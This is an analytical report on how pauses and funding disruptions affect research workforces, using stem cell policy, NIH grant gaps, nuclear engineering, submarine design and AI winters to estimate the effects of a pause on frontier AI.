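Levine's surveys seemed to support that fear. In autumn 2005, 365 US stem cell scientists answered questions about their plans, and early the next year 1,029 biomedical researchers in less contentious fields answered similar ones. Among laboratory heads, 34 per cent of the stem cell scientists thought they would probably leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21 per cent of the others. Working in a restrictive state appeared to add about 1.1 points to stem cell scientists' likelihood of leaving, on a ten-point scale, beyond any effect those states had on other researchers.

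Job offers followed a similar pattern. California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes an article in which Levine reported that heads of stem cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as their counterparts to have had any job offer in the past year, and 5.3 times as likely to have had one from abroad. About 34 per cent of stem cell scientists' offers came from California, compared with 11 per cent of offers in the other fields.

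The addresses on scientists' papers show whether they actually moved. Among US life scientists who moved to another city between 1998 and 2002, those working on human embryonic stem cells were about as likely as others to go abroad. Among the stem cell scientists who moved, the proportion going abroad jumped in 2003, possibly by chance, but it soon fell back, and after 2005 it was slightly below the average for life scientists.

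The evidence for a move to California is stronger. Of the human embryonic stem cell researchers who changed city, about 5 per cent went to California in 2003 and 12 per cent in 2006, after Proposition 71. The share then returned to about 7 per cent, the norm for life scientists. Researchers already in California also became less likely to leave. Levine's respondents therefore predicted where scientists would go better than they predicted how many would leave the country.

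One reason for the difference is that scientists can express interest in a job without committing to it. Levine asked scientists outside New Jersey to rate their interest in working there, and the average rose from 3.0 to 6.9 out of 10 when they considered a hypothetical $380 million state programme. Moving means leaving colleagues, and 37 per cent of laboratory heads named collaborators as the most important influence on a decision to move, compared with 15 per cent who named state funding. *Multiscale impact of researcher mobility* cites a large study in which researchers were less likely to relocate if they had recently won a competitive grant or had children in high school.

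Job offers are also a poor measure of how much scientists want to escape a policy. Universities compete for people in any exciting new field, and the comparison group worked in quieter ones. A scientist with an offer from Singapore could use it to negotiate a better post at home. By 2005, many scientists would also have had less reason to leave, because donors and state governments were starting to replace the missing federal money.

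The address records have weaknesses too. Few human embryonic stem cell researchers moved in any one year, so a modest rise in emigration would be hard to detect. These figures also describe only where movers went, so they would not show an increase in moving that left the mix of destinations unchanged. People who gave up research would disappear from the records. The evidence rules out a mass exodus, but not the loss of a few dozen people, which could matter in such a small field.

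Junior researchers may be the easiest to redirect. In Levine's surveys, 73 per cent of junior stem cell scientists expected to leave their institution within a few years, but so did 79 per cent of junior researchers in other fields, because their posts are temporary. A restriction can change where they go next without making them give up a secure job.

*Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* found that permissive policies helped predict which countries scientists preferred. Among US scientists, China, a permissive country, appealed mainly to members of the Chinese diaspora. Permissive rules probably attract few people who have no other tie to a country.

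The same caution applies to recent surveys of American scientists. *Federal Policy Changes and Career Stability Among NIH K-Award Recipients* covers about 1,900 people with NIH grants for developing a research career. Of these, 18 per cent felt much less likely to continue in research than a year earlier, and 63 per cent said government restrictions on research topics influenced how they felt. The stem cell case suggests that fewer will actually leave.

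The think tank ITIF (2026) cites a survey of 1,000 NIH-funded researchers in which 13 per cent said their laboratories had already lost people to other countries because of changes in NIH funding. The share of researchers who left is probably much lower, because a laboratory usually employs several people and one departure was enough for a respondent to report a loss.

### When the rules keep changing

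President Obama lifted the limits in March 2009, but scientists still could not be sure of federal funding. In August 2010 a judge halted all federal grants for human embryonic stem cell research, in response to a lawsuit by opponents. The halt lasted only from late August to early September, according to Georgia Tech (2011), but the case continued.

Levine surveyed 370 US stem cell scientists that November. California Healthline's *Survey* reports that 50 of them were delaying plans for embryonic stem cell research, 34 were shifting away from it, and 44 said that policy uncertainty was impeding further research. Even if all 34 left embryonic stem cell research, the loss would be about 9 per cent of those surveyed, some of whom worked on other kinds of stem cell.

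Scientists were more likely to report a substantial effect from the continuing uncertainty than from the halt itself, according to the Cell Press release *Ongoing policy uncertainty is detrimental for stem cell scientists* (2011). Some had put off hiring staff. This makes sense because a laboratory can survive a few weeks without new grants, but a new project or employee needs years of funding. A short pause on AI development might likewise do more harm by making researchers fear its renewal than by interrupting their work. However, Levine had no comparison group this time, and the scientists had an obvious interest in stressing the harm.

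Scientists also kept relying heavily on a few old stem cell lines after the rules changed and they no longer had to. Owen-Smith noted in *Expand and Regularize Funding for Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* that the newly eligible lines had not yet appeared in research in significant numbers. Scientists had good reasons to keep using the old lines, because they knew how these lines behaved and could compare results with earlier work.

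### Two shorter halts

Biologists have also voluntarily halted some of their work. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading molecular biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared the experiments might produce dangerous microbes. Researchers appear to have complied almost everywhere, and in February 1975 participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules.

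The moratorium lasted seven months, which is too short for many people to change career, and the biologists could carry on with other experiments in the meantime. There seems to be no systematic record of anyone leaving the field because of it. The best-known move came later, when Tom Maniatis, a young biologist at Harvard, went to the California Institute of Technology after the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped some recombinant DNA work in 1976. He later returned. This is only one case, but it again shows a scientist moving within a country to avoid a local restriction.

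In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause lasted until December 2017 and initially stopped 21 projects, though the NIH later let 10 continue. Three years is long enough to affect a doctoral student's choice of topic or a young researcher's next job. But nobody appears to have traced the researchers' careers, and with so few projects even a large effect would be hard to measure. Neither halt is therefore good evidence that a pause leaves careers unharmed.

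### What carries over to AI

The stem cell researchers were nearly all academics. Fewer than 3 per cent of those working on human embryonic cells gave a company as their employer. By contrast, most of the US AI researchers whom Akcigit and colleagues tracked worked in industry by 2019. A limit on federal grants for some kind of AI research would therefore not affect most jobs in the field. University researchers who wanted to continue could often find a company willing to employ them, so the limit might mainly speed up the move into industry that is already under way.

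US stem cell scientists recovered by using private money, which stayed legal throughout. A legal pause on frontier AI would restrict the private companies themselves. If it also bound universities, it would close that route, and Germany or Japan would be a better precedent than the US. Donors would also find it harder to fund frontier AI work than a separate stem cell laboratory, because training the largest models costs far more.

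Companies can suffer even when a government restricts only public funding. *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization*, by Huang and Jong (2014), examined 633 commercial projects to develop cell therapies around the world. After the 2001 policy, US firms started fewer projects relative to firms elsewhere, and more of those projects failed. The damage extended beyond embryonic stem cells, the policy's target, to other cell therapies. The paper's explanation is that firms depend on university research for ideas, expertise and staff.

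AI companies do much of their own research, so they depend less on universities for ideas, but they still recruit many university-trained people. Limits on academic AI research might therefore affect companies slowly, through the supply of new researchers.

Changing topics would probably be easier for AI researchers than for stem cell biologists. A stem cell biologist needs particular cells and the skill to keep them alive, whereas many AI researchers can apply the same programming and mathematics to a smaller model or to safety research. The stem cell studies offer little direct evidence on how scientists change topics. Furman and colleagues followed citations to a core set of papers, so they could not see what a scientist did after moving to an unrelated field.

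The effect of a pause would also depend heavily on whether researchers agreed with it. Furman and colleagues expect scientists to work around a restriction most when the field is exciting, other money is available and they reject the reasons for the policy. All three conditions held for stem cell research. The biologists in 1974, by contrast, had proposed the halt themselves and largely kept to it. AI researchers disagree about the dangers of frontier AI, so some would probably welcome a pause and turn to other work while others looked for ways around it.

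## How many researchers does a short interruption drive out for good?

There are good records of what happened to people's careers after short gaps in laboratories' grant funding, but not after the halts of 1974 and 2014. When an American biomedical laboratory's only large grant lapses for a few weeks or months, about 30 of every 1,000 people who work there leave US employment who would otherwise have stayed, and the loss lasts at least five years. Among doctoral students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a doctorate), the figure is about 60.

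### Following people through a funding gap

The NIH's standard grant, the R01, supports a laboratory for four or five years, and then the head of the laboratory must apply to renew it. A renewal can arrive late because Congress passed the federal budget late, or because reviewers rejected the first application and approved the second. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, used these delays to test how a brief stop affects careers. They looked only at grants that the NIH eventually renewed, and counted a gap of more than 30 days as an interruption. About a fifth of renewals between 2005 and 2018 were interrupted, and the median interruption lasted 88 days.

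They followed the people in these laboratories by linking several sets of records:

1. A public NIH database gave the dates when each grant expired and restarted, and the name of the scientist who held it.
2. Payment records from 33 research universities listed everyone whom that scientist's grants had paid in the year before the grant expired.
3. Tax and unemployment insurance records showed whether these people worked in the US between 2005 and 2018, for whom, and for how much.
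4. The 2020 census showed who still lived in the country, and a database of biomedical papers showed who was publishing.

Tham and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare people in interrupted laboratories with people in laboratories whose grants expired in the same year but restarted on time. The two groups' careers had followed parallel trends before the grants expired. Interrupted laboratories had, if anything, been publishing more, so the results don't seem to come from weak laboratories losing both money and staff.

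The most convincing check uses 13,500 people whose laboratories held several large grants. A gap in one grant had no detectable effect on whether they kept working, since the head of the laboratory could pay them from another. If a hidden problem such as bad management were causing both late renewals and departures, more people should have left these laboratories after a gap too.

### People per thousand

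The main results come from 4,200 people in 600 laboratories that relied on a single R01. An interruption raised their chance of having no US earnings by 3 percentage points, averaged over the next five years. The paper describes this as an increase of almost 40 per cent, relative to the rise that occurred even in laboratories without an interruption. There, the share of people with no US earnings rose from 4.2 per cent just before the grant expired to 12.3 per cent five years later. The 3 points are 37 per cent of that 8.1-point rise.

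Out of 1,000 people, about 81 would have dropped out of US employment anyway, and about 30 more drop out because of the interruption. The range of uncertainty around that 30 is wide, from about 7 to 53.

| Per 1,000 people in interrupted single-grant laboratories | Extra people with no US job | Extra people with no US job and absent from the 2020 census | Extra people with no US job and no papers in a given year |
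|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30 | 16 | 26 |
| Doctoral students and postdocs | 61 | 43 | 59 |
| Other staff | 26 (may be chance) | 11 (may be chance) | 20 (may be chance) |
| Faculty | 3 (may be chance) | −2 (may be chance) | −4 (may be chance) |

Trainees suffered most, probably because their posts are temporary and often depend on the grant, whereas many faculty have permanent contracts. About half of the people whom a gap pushed out of US work appear to have left the country, as do 70 per cent of the trainees among them. Tham and colleagues call these departures permanent, but the census counts people on a single date, so some may have come back later.

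The last column shows only that these people had no papers in a given year, although Tham and colleagues conclude that most of them cut back on publishing. Many technicians and students publish nothing in a typical year even when their funding is secure, and a scientist working for a foreign company may do useful research without publishing it. The loss to science worldwide is therefore probably smaller than 26 per 1,000.

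Many of the people who left universities would have left soon anyway. An interruption immediately cut the chance of working at a US university by 5 percentage points, but the difference disappeared after two years as people from other laboratories left too. The rise in people without US work, however, lasted.

Those who kept working in the US earned about 20 per cent less over five years than their counterparts, and the gap grew with time. They moved to new university jobs more often than their counterparts but to new industry jobs no more often, so they seem to have been hurrying to find another academic post. The comparison covers only people with US earnings every year, which could bias it in either direction.

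Longer funding gaps did not push out more people than short ones. Gaps of 30 to 90 days pushed out about 45 people per 1,000 and longer gaps about 11, though the difference may be chance. One explanation is that staff start looking for other work when they don't know whether the money will come, and have left by the time it does. One laboratory head told Tham and colleagues about losing a technician this way. A pause with a credible end date might push out fewer people than a funding gap of the same length, because employers would know how long they had to keep paying staff.

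These gaps cause only a small loss to the workforce as a whole. Only about a quarter of the people studied worked in single-grant laboratories, and about a fifth of those laboratories had an interruption. The loss comes to between one and two of every 1,000 people studied.

### The American science cuts since 2025

Each of those gaps affected one laboratory while its neighbours kept working, so a postdoc who lost a job could look for another nearby. When many laboratories lose money at once, there are fewer places to go, and Tham and colleagues expect the damage to be greater. Funding losses across many US laboratories since early 2025 are a test of that prediction.

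In 2025 the NIH cancelled 2,291 active grants, withdrawing $2.45 billion (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers’ demographic groups*, 2026). It froze another 1,534 (CIDRAP, *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts*, 2026). It also made 12,588 new awards, down from an annual average of 16,099 over the previous ten years (ITIF, *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership*, 2025). Total spending fell much less because the agency began paying for several years of a grant at once, which meant the same money reached fewer laboratories.

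Courts and Congress have since reversed some of the cuts. But Knott (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds NIH Awarded 7,400 Fewer Grants* that the NIH still awarded nearly 12 per cent fewer grants in the 2026 financial year than in the year before President Trump returned to office.

Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, measured how young scientists felt about this near the start. They were already studying how 2,466 biomedical laboratories were managed, so in March 2025 they sent a short survey to the doctoral students and postdocs in them. The 916 who answered in full said how they felt at the time and how they had felt six months earlier.

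| | Six months earlier | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to stay in academia | 66% | 44% |
| Likely to stay in the US | 93% | 72% |
| Satisfied with, or neutral about, having pursued a PhD | 92% | 76% |

People who are upset may remember the past as better than it was. Azoulay and colleagues could check for this bias in 262 respondents who had answered the question about the PhD before the end of 2024, and Harvard University's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026) reports that they found no sign of it. The check did not cover the two questions about staying. The response rate was only 8.3 per cent, and although respondents resembled non-respondents in career stage and country of first degree, angry or worried scientists may have been more likely to reply.

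Azoulay and colleagues call such intentions "leading indicators" of departure. They may be right about the direction, but the fall of 21 points probably greatly overstates how many people will leave. It equals 210 people per 1,000, about five times the 43 per 1,000 trainees who apparently left the country when their laboratory's only large grant lapsed. The shock in 2025 was much broader, so actual emigration could well exceed 43 per 1,000. Still, Sadun cautions that people don't always follow through, and American stem cell scientists in the 2000s mostly did not.

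### Behaviour so far

The clearest change is that fewer people are starting doctorates. The number of new full-time doctoral students in science, engineering and health fell by 9.9 per cent in 2025, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) in *First-Time, Full-Time Enrollment in Master’s and Doctoral Programs Declined* (2026). But the total number of doctoral students rose by 0.9 per cent to a record, because the large cohorts from earlier years were still enrolled.

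*美国博士新生骤降10%，特朗普动摇美国人才根基？* (周, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same survey, puts the total number of new students at 46,264. The number on temporary visas fell by 16.2 per cent and the number of US citizens and permanent residents by 4.4 per cent, so visa holders account for about three quarters of the drop. The sharp fall followed several years of growth and left the 2025 intake almost the same size as the 2019 intake of 46,525.

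A further fall is likely for 2026. Miller and Smith report in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* that 55 major research universities admitted 15 per cent fewer doctoral applicants for autumn 2026 than a year earlier. Applications from abroad fell by 21 per cent. Applications from Americans rose by 3 per cent, so they were still interested, but universities had fewer places for them. Miller and Smith work for the Association of American Universities, which campaigns for research funding, but it has no obvious reason to invent a rise in domestic applications.

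Universities are cautious about admitting doctoral students because each one commits them to five or six years of support. Some departments may now admit students only if they can show where the money will come from. Some existing students have also lost their projects and need extra time to finish, which leaves fewer places for new students. AIP's *Estimated Decline in New Graduate Physics Program Enrollments, Fall 2025* (2025) estimates that new graduate enrolment in physics fell by 7 to 9 per cent in 2025, and reports that more than half of the programmes that had planned a smaller intake gave lost or uncertain federal funding as a key reason.

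Wosen, in *Enrollment in biomedical degree programs rose last fall despite funding turmoil*, found that student numbers grew in biomedicine, the field with the most severe cuts. But total enrolment responds slowly, and many students had chosen their courses before the cuts began. For foreign students, visas are a faster measure. The US issued a third fewer student visas in 2025, according to Agarwal, in *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future*. Some of that fall reflects immigration policy rather than cuts to research funding.

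Much less is known about people who were already researchers. Fortune's *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026) acknowledged that, as of October 2026, there was still no national count of scientists who had left. The article, by the Associated Press, describes individual cases, such as a marine scientist who moved from California to Helsinki. It also cites the American Institute of Physics, which found that people who earned physics doctorates in 2025 left the US at the highest rate in 30 years. Like the students in Tham and colleagues' laboratories, these graduates were between posts, when people are easiest to drive out.

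More than 10,000 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics had lost or left federal jobs by early 2026, according to *U.S. scientists are being lured abroad* (Scoles, 2026). Many of them may have found other research jobs in the US. Tax records would show whether they did, but those will take years to accumulate.

Counting people who leave also misses scientists who keep their posts but lose their teams. Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) describes a 60-year-old Harvard scientist named Eddy, whose laboratory is empty after a grant stopped. Eddy estimates that the loss set the work back a decade and says it is "probably not recoverable" at that stage of a career.

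### Would AI researchers be more likely to leave?

After an interruption, AI researchers would probably be less likely than biomedical scientists to end up without work, and more likely to leave the kind of research they had been doing. The biomedical scientists who lost their places did not move into American companies in greater numbers. AI researchers in universities could move to companies more easily and for much more money, and many would continue to do AI research there.

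If a pause stopped the companies' own frontier work as well, most AI researchers could still find well-paid work in software or finance, though slower hiring of junior programmers makes this less certain for the youngest. Employment might then stay high while the number of people doing AI research fell sharply. For AI, the figure of 30 per 1,000 may overstate how many would stop working and understate how many would leave research.

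High demand from companies doesn't protect doctoral places in AI either. Miller and Smith report that universities have turned away highly qualified AI applicants along with everyone else, since company demand for graduates doesn't fund their training. AI also depends more on foreign students than biomedicine does. In the biomedical laboratories, foreign-born staff seemed less likely than Americans to stop working in the US, perhaps because their visas tied them to their employers, but those who did stop seem to have left the country. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a larger share of the people displaced by an interruption would go abroad in AI than in biomedicine.

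The number of researchers lost would depend heavily on whether their employers had other money. A large technology company could move staff from a paused project to its other products, much as the head of a laboratory with several grants can move salaries between them. A start-up with one product, or a university group with one grant, could not. At the rate for single-grant laboratories, the top AI companies would lose about 150 of their roughly 5,000 technical staff after a short interruption, or about 300 at the rate for trainees. If the companies could protect their staff as well as the multiple-grant laboratories did, the loss might be close to zero.

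## What happens to training and skills when a field stands still for years?

A laboratory that loses staff in a three-month funding gap can usually hire replacements from the same universities. After a field has stood still for ten or twenty years, some of those universities may have closed the relevant departments, and many of the people who knew how to do the work will have retired. American nuclear engineering, British submarine design and AI itself have all been through long downturns. In nuclear engineering, student numbers fell by two thirds but mostly recovered within ten years once there were jobs again. Britain found lost experience harder to replace and had to bring in American submarine designers.

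### The fall and recovery of nuclear engineering

The Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education (ORISE) surveys nuclear engineering programmes for the US Department of Energy. The table combines ORISE's *Nuclear Engineering Enrollments & Degrees Survey Data 50-Year Trend Assessment, 1966-2015* (2017) with its degree counts for 2022. Enrolment covers undergraduates in their last two years and graduate students.

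| | Peak | Low point | Fall | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | nearly 3,900 (1975) | about 1,215 (2000) | 69% | over 3,450 (2015) |
| Bachelor's degrees | nearly 865 (1978) | 120 (2001) | 86% | 454 (2022) |
| Master's degrees | over 550 (1977) | 130 (2002) | 76% | 267 (2022) |
| Doctorates | over 180 (1970) | about 65 (2002) | 64% | 208 (2022) |

The number of doctorates varied less from year to year than the number of other degrees, but it still fell by nearly two thirds over three decades. Government work may have limited the yearly swings. Of the 2022 doctoral graduates who reported their plans, the largest group was going to work for the contractors that run the Energy Department's national laboratories.

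The number of programmes fell from 77 in 1975 to 38 in 2000, and was still only 35 in 2015. But those 35 taught nearly three times as many students as the 38 had. The average programme had about 51 students in 1975, 32 in 2000 and 99 in 2015. Apparently a field can rebuild its student numbers without reopening the departments it lost, as long as enough others survive to expand.

### Orders, accidents and rules

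Enrolment peaked four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania power station where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. Bachelor's degrees peaked one year before the accident, so it can't have started the decline.

A collapse in orders for new reactors fits the timing of the enrolment decline better. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, only a handful a year from 1975, and none between 1979 and the late 2000s. Graduate enrolment peaked in 1975. Undergraduate enrolment peaked in 1977, roughly when the last students who started college before the collapse would have reached their final year.

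Accidents may have deepened the decline. IEEE Spectrum's *Core Studies Make Comeback*, an article from about 2001, describes a subject that students saw as dangerous and that people frowned on at cocktail parties. But its figures also point to jobs. The number of undergraduates in their last two years fell from 1,800 in 1992 to just over 500 in 2000. If that count is comparable with ORISE's, undergraduate numbers fell by only about a sixth between 1977 and 1992, a period that included both Three Mile Island and the far worse Chernobyl disaster of 1986. They then fell by more than two thirds in eight years without an accident on that scale. (The two counts differ slightly for 2000 and may differ more for earlier years, so the exact split is uncertain.)

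The steep fall came while the industry was cutting staff and finishing the last of the reactors ordered in the 1970s. Public mood could still have had a slow effect, because the students of the 1990s had grown up with the accidents and their aftermath.

The effect of regulation is the hardest to isolate. The US never banned nuclear power, but it tightened safety rules during the 1970s and again after Three Mile Island, which made reactors slower and more expensive to build. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also discouraged utilities from building them. Regulation probably affected students mainly by reducing the number of reactors and therefore of jobs, and enrolment figures don't distinguish its effect from that of the other things that reduced construction.

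### A shortage that nobody noticed until 1998

For most of the 1990s, employers had no trouble finding nuclear engineers because they needed fewer each year. In 1990 the National Research Council forecast the coming retirements, but the shortage didn't become obvious until about 1998. By then, universities including Cornell and the University of Virginia had closed their nuclear engineering departments. By 2001, three in ten of the engineers who had entered the field in the 1960s and 1970s were due to retire within five years, and there were three jobs for each new graduate.

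The response was quick and fairly cheap. From 1998 the Energy Department gave about $5 million a year to university research and campus reactors, and it began funding more than 50 undergraduate scholarships a year. At Texas A&M University the number of undergraduates studying nuclear engineering rose from 55 in 1998 to 134 in 2001. President Bush's support for nuclear energy and the extension of old plants' licences also contributed to the rise. Nationally, enrolment had passed 3,000 by 2010.

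A pause on AI could hide a shortage of researchers in the same way. Companies would be hiring fewer of them, so a fall in the number of new researchers would cause no visible trouble until hiring resumed. Until then, universities would have little reason to protect places on their courses.

The nuclear recovery also stalled. Universities awarded more than 600 bachelor's degrees in every year ORISE reports from 2012 to 2019, but only 444 in 2021 and 454 in 2022. Many of the 2021 graduates would have chosen their subject soon after 2017, when the reactor builder Westinghouse went bankrupt and utilities in South Carolina abandoned two half-built reactors. The pandemic may also have contributed. Some of the fall could reflect missing data, since ORISE's *Nuclear Engineering Enrollments and Degrees Survey* notes that only 31 of the 35 programmes supplied degree figures.

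The number of nuclear engineering doctorates reached its highest level since 1966 in the same year. Nuclear News' *ORISE report focuses on nuclear engineering degrees and enrollments* (2024) gives an updated total of 211. Like the rise in computer science doctorates in 2025, the high number probably reflects students who entered the field years earlier.

Demand has since picked up. Penn State's *$2M DOE grant to fund development of nuclear industry readiness program* (2026) cites a projection that the workforce at American reactors will grow from about 100,000 to 375,000 by 2050, and reports that the Energy Department has given $49 million to ten university-led training projects. Universities are reacting more cautiously. *LSU eyes nuclear power engineering major as industry demand builds* (White, 2026) reports that Louisiana State University may turn its minor in nuclear power engineering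 into a major if staff, students and industry show enough interest. Its first students would not graduate until the 2030s.

### Can a field forget how to do something?

Enrolment figures don't measure skill, and a new graduate can't do everything a retiring engineer could. Part of the difference is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and from colleagues, and which written records don't fully convey.

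MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), argue that nuclear weapons design depends so much on tacit knowledge that the world could lose the ability to make the bomb. Textbook physics would survive a long halt. But if no one designed or built a weapon for, say, two generations, the people with practical skill would die without successors, and a later government would have to reinvent much of what they knew.

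The argument rests on three kinds of evidence:

- **The wartime Los Alamos laboratory.** Physicists understood the idea of an atomic bomb by early 1943 and thought that designing one would be fairly easy. A plan from late 1942 provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on practical problems such as how to mould explosives without cracks or bubbles.
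- **Interviews with nearly 50 current or retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories.** Designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but regarded a prediction as pretty good if it came within 25 per cent of a bomb's actual explosive power. They relied on judgement for the rest. A newcomer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook and failed.
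- **Attempts to copy the bomb.** The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design in June 1945. Soviet scientists still needed four years to build their own, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original.

Very few people had this skill. One interviewee estimated that the US had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s and had never had more than 80.

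The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the Soviet Union, devastated by war, had to build a plutonium industry from nothing, so a shortage of material may explain much of the four years. The designers' testimony also calls for some caution, because governments were considering a permanent ban on nuclear tests at the time, and people whose work depended on testing had a reason to stress how much it taught them.

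An experiment from the 1960s suggests that outsiders can recover a field's ideas from its publications, which seems to count against the argument. The Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design an atomic bomb using only unclassified information. They succeeded, as the title of Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* indicates. But they produced only a design on paper, and much of the difficulty at Los Alamos lay in making the parts, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have built the bomb.

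MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that a government starting again would at least know that the task was possible and roughly how hard it was. They also concede that civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons work would keep some of the relevant skills alive, and that there might be easier ways to make a crude bomb. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, accordingly treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of permanently dismantling a weapons programme, along with removing its materials and institutions.

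The US ended its nuclear test explosions in 1992, which partly tested the designers' fears. For decades afterwards, its laboratories kept vouching for the arsenal using simulations and smaller experiments. However, they kept their funding and much of their staff, so the work never stopped completely. The experience suggests that specialists can preserve a good deal of skill by practising on related problems, although nobody could be entirely sure how much without test explosions.

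AI research is probably less vulnerable to this kind of loss than bomb-making, because much of what researchers know is contained in code and trained models that would still run on suitable computers after ten years. But the judgement needed to run a very large training project seems closer to what the weapons designers described. Someone has to decide which small experiments to trust and what to do when the training of a huge model goes wrong, and few people have done this at the largest scale. A pause on large training runs would stop those people practising and stop others learning from them, though most other AI skills would stay in daily use. What those few people know would also go out of date more slowly than usual, because the frontier would stay roughly where they left it.

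### What a gap in submarine design cost Britain

The harm from lost experience is easier to see in the Astute class, Britain's current nuclear attack submarines. The research institute RAND examined the programme for the Ministry of Defence in *Learning from Experience* (2011). When work on the design began in earnest in 1997, almost 20 years had passed since Britain designed its previous class, the Vanguard. The government had cut military spending after the Cold War, and employment at the Barrow shipyard, which builds all of Britain's nuclear submarines, fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000.

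The yard designed and built surface ships in the meantime, which kept part of its workforce employed but did little to preserve its submarine skills. A technology company that moved its frontier researchers to other products during a pause might have the same problem. It would still have good engineers, but after several years they might be out of practice at the paused work.

By August 2002 the Astute programme was more than three years late. In 2003 the ministry turned to Electric Boat, an American shipyard that had designed submarines more recently. About 100 of its designers and managers worked on the Astute, roughly a dozen of them in Barrow and the rest in the US. They set up the design software and processes, produced detailed drawings and taught staff at the Barrow yard newer building methods. An Electric Boat employee eventually became the project's director at Barrow.

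The first submarine was 57 months late, and by 2009 the estimated cost of the contract had risen by £1.35 billion, or 53 per cent. Testing also suffered because the yard hadn't tested the first submarine of a new class for almost 17 years.

RAND calls the gap a "big contributor" to these problems but doesn't say how much of the delay or cost it caused. Plenty else went wrong:

- The ministry handed responsibility for the design to GEC Marconi, a company that had never designed a submarine.
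- It also cut its own staff at the shipyard from 50 to four, so it was slow to notice trouble.
- The yard's ownership changed three times in less than five years.
- Both the ministry and the company wrongly expected new design software to save labour.
- Inflation was higher than the contract assumed.

Some of these mistakes were partly due to lost experience. For example, the contract paid the yard according to how much pipe and cable it had installed, so workers installed them before the design was ready and later had to rip them out. A more experienced customer might have foreseen this. But inflation and changes of ownership had nothing to do with lost skill, so the gap can't account for the whole £1.35 billion.

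The British at Barrow also relearned what they had forgotten from people at Electric Boat, who had carried on. If one country paused AI development, its researchers could later do the same with people elsewhere who had kept working. After a worldwide pause that everyone obeyed, no such people would exist, though no country would have moved ahead in the meantime.

The US Navy faced a gap of its own a few years later and asked in advance what it should do. Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007), in *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, compared the cost of keeping surplus designers with the cost of letting them go and rebuilding the workforce later, and found that keeping them was cheaper. In their model, the best minimum was about 800 designers and engineers at Electric Boat and 1,050 at the other submarine yard, Newport News, including those still needed for current work. These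 numbers shift by a few hundred depending on the model's assumptions.

Submarine designers who are kept on between projects still need work that maintains their skills. Schank and colleagues suggested having them design improvements to the existing class, or new submarines that the Navy might never build, but doubted that even doing both would preserve skills as well as a real project. They preferred to avoid the gap by starting the next design five years early and spreading the work over 20 years instead of 15. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a slowdown in which companies trained fewer large models but never stopped training them.

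### The AI winters

AI has had lean periods too, which researchers call AI winters. The online encyclopaedia article *AI winter* traces the term to a public debate at the field's main American conference in 1984. People usually count two winters, one in the 1970s and another starting in the late 1980s.

*There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Haigh, 2023) argues that the field of AI grew steadily in the 1970s despite cuts in Britain and the US. The usual account of the decade starts in 1973, when the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for a British research council. Britain then greatly reduced its AI research, and in the same period the US military's research agency cut its support for AI at universities. But membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, according to Haigh's lecture slides.

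The two accounts mostly describe different people. Leading laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did lose easy government money, according to the podcast network TWiT's summary of an interview with Haigh, and their members later described a general freeze. Most researchers worked elsewhere. Joining a society costs much less than employing a researcher, so membership may have grown faster than actual research, but a near tripling is hard to reconcile with a shrinking field. A field can evidently lose a major funder without shrinking if interest in it is growing elsewhere.

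The second slump was real. Haigh's column *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a 1980s bubble that government money helped inflate. The market collapsed in 1987 for Lisp machines, which were computers built for AI programs. The following year the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large American military programme, stopped new spending on AI. Haigh reports in a later column for the same magazine that total attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak, reached its lowest point around 1999, and didn't fully recover until the early 2010s.

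Haigh found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established AI academics left in large numbers for other parts of computer science. But grants became harder to win, which left fewer openings for doctoral students and postdocs. Junior researchers also bore most of the losses when biomedical laboratories had funding gaps. The drop in conference attendance probably exaggerates how many researchers AI lost, because a boom also attracts salespeople and curious outsiders, who stop coming first.

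Teaching survived more easily in AI than in nuclear engineering, partly because most AI academics belonged to computer science departments, which had plenty of other students and stayed open whatever happened to AI. Many nuclear engineers taught in separate departments, which universities could close when students stopped coming. A pause would therefore be unlikely to close the departments that train AI researchers, although universities might cancel some of the separate AI degrees they have recently created.

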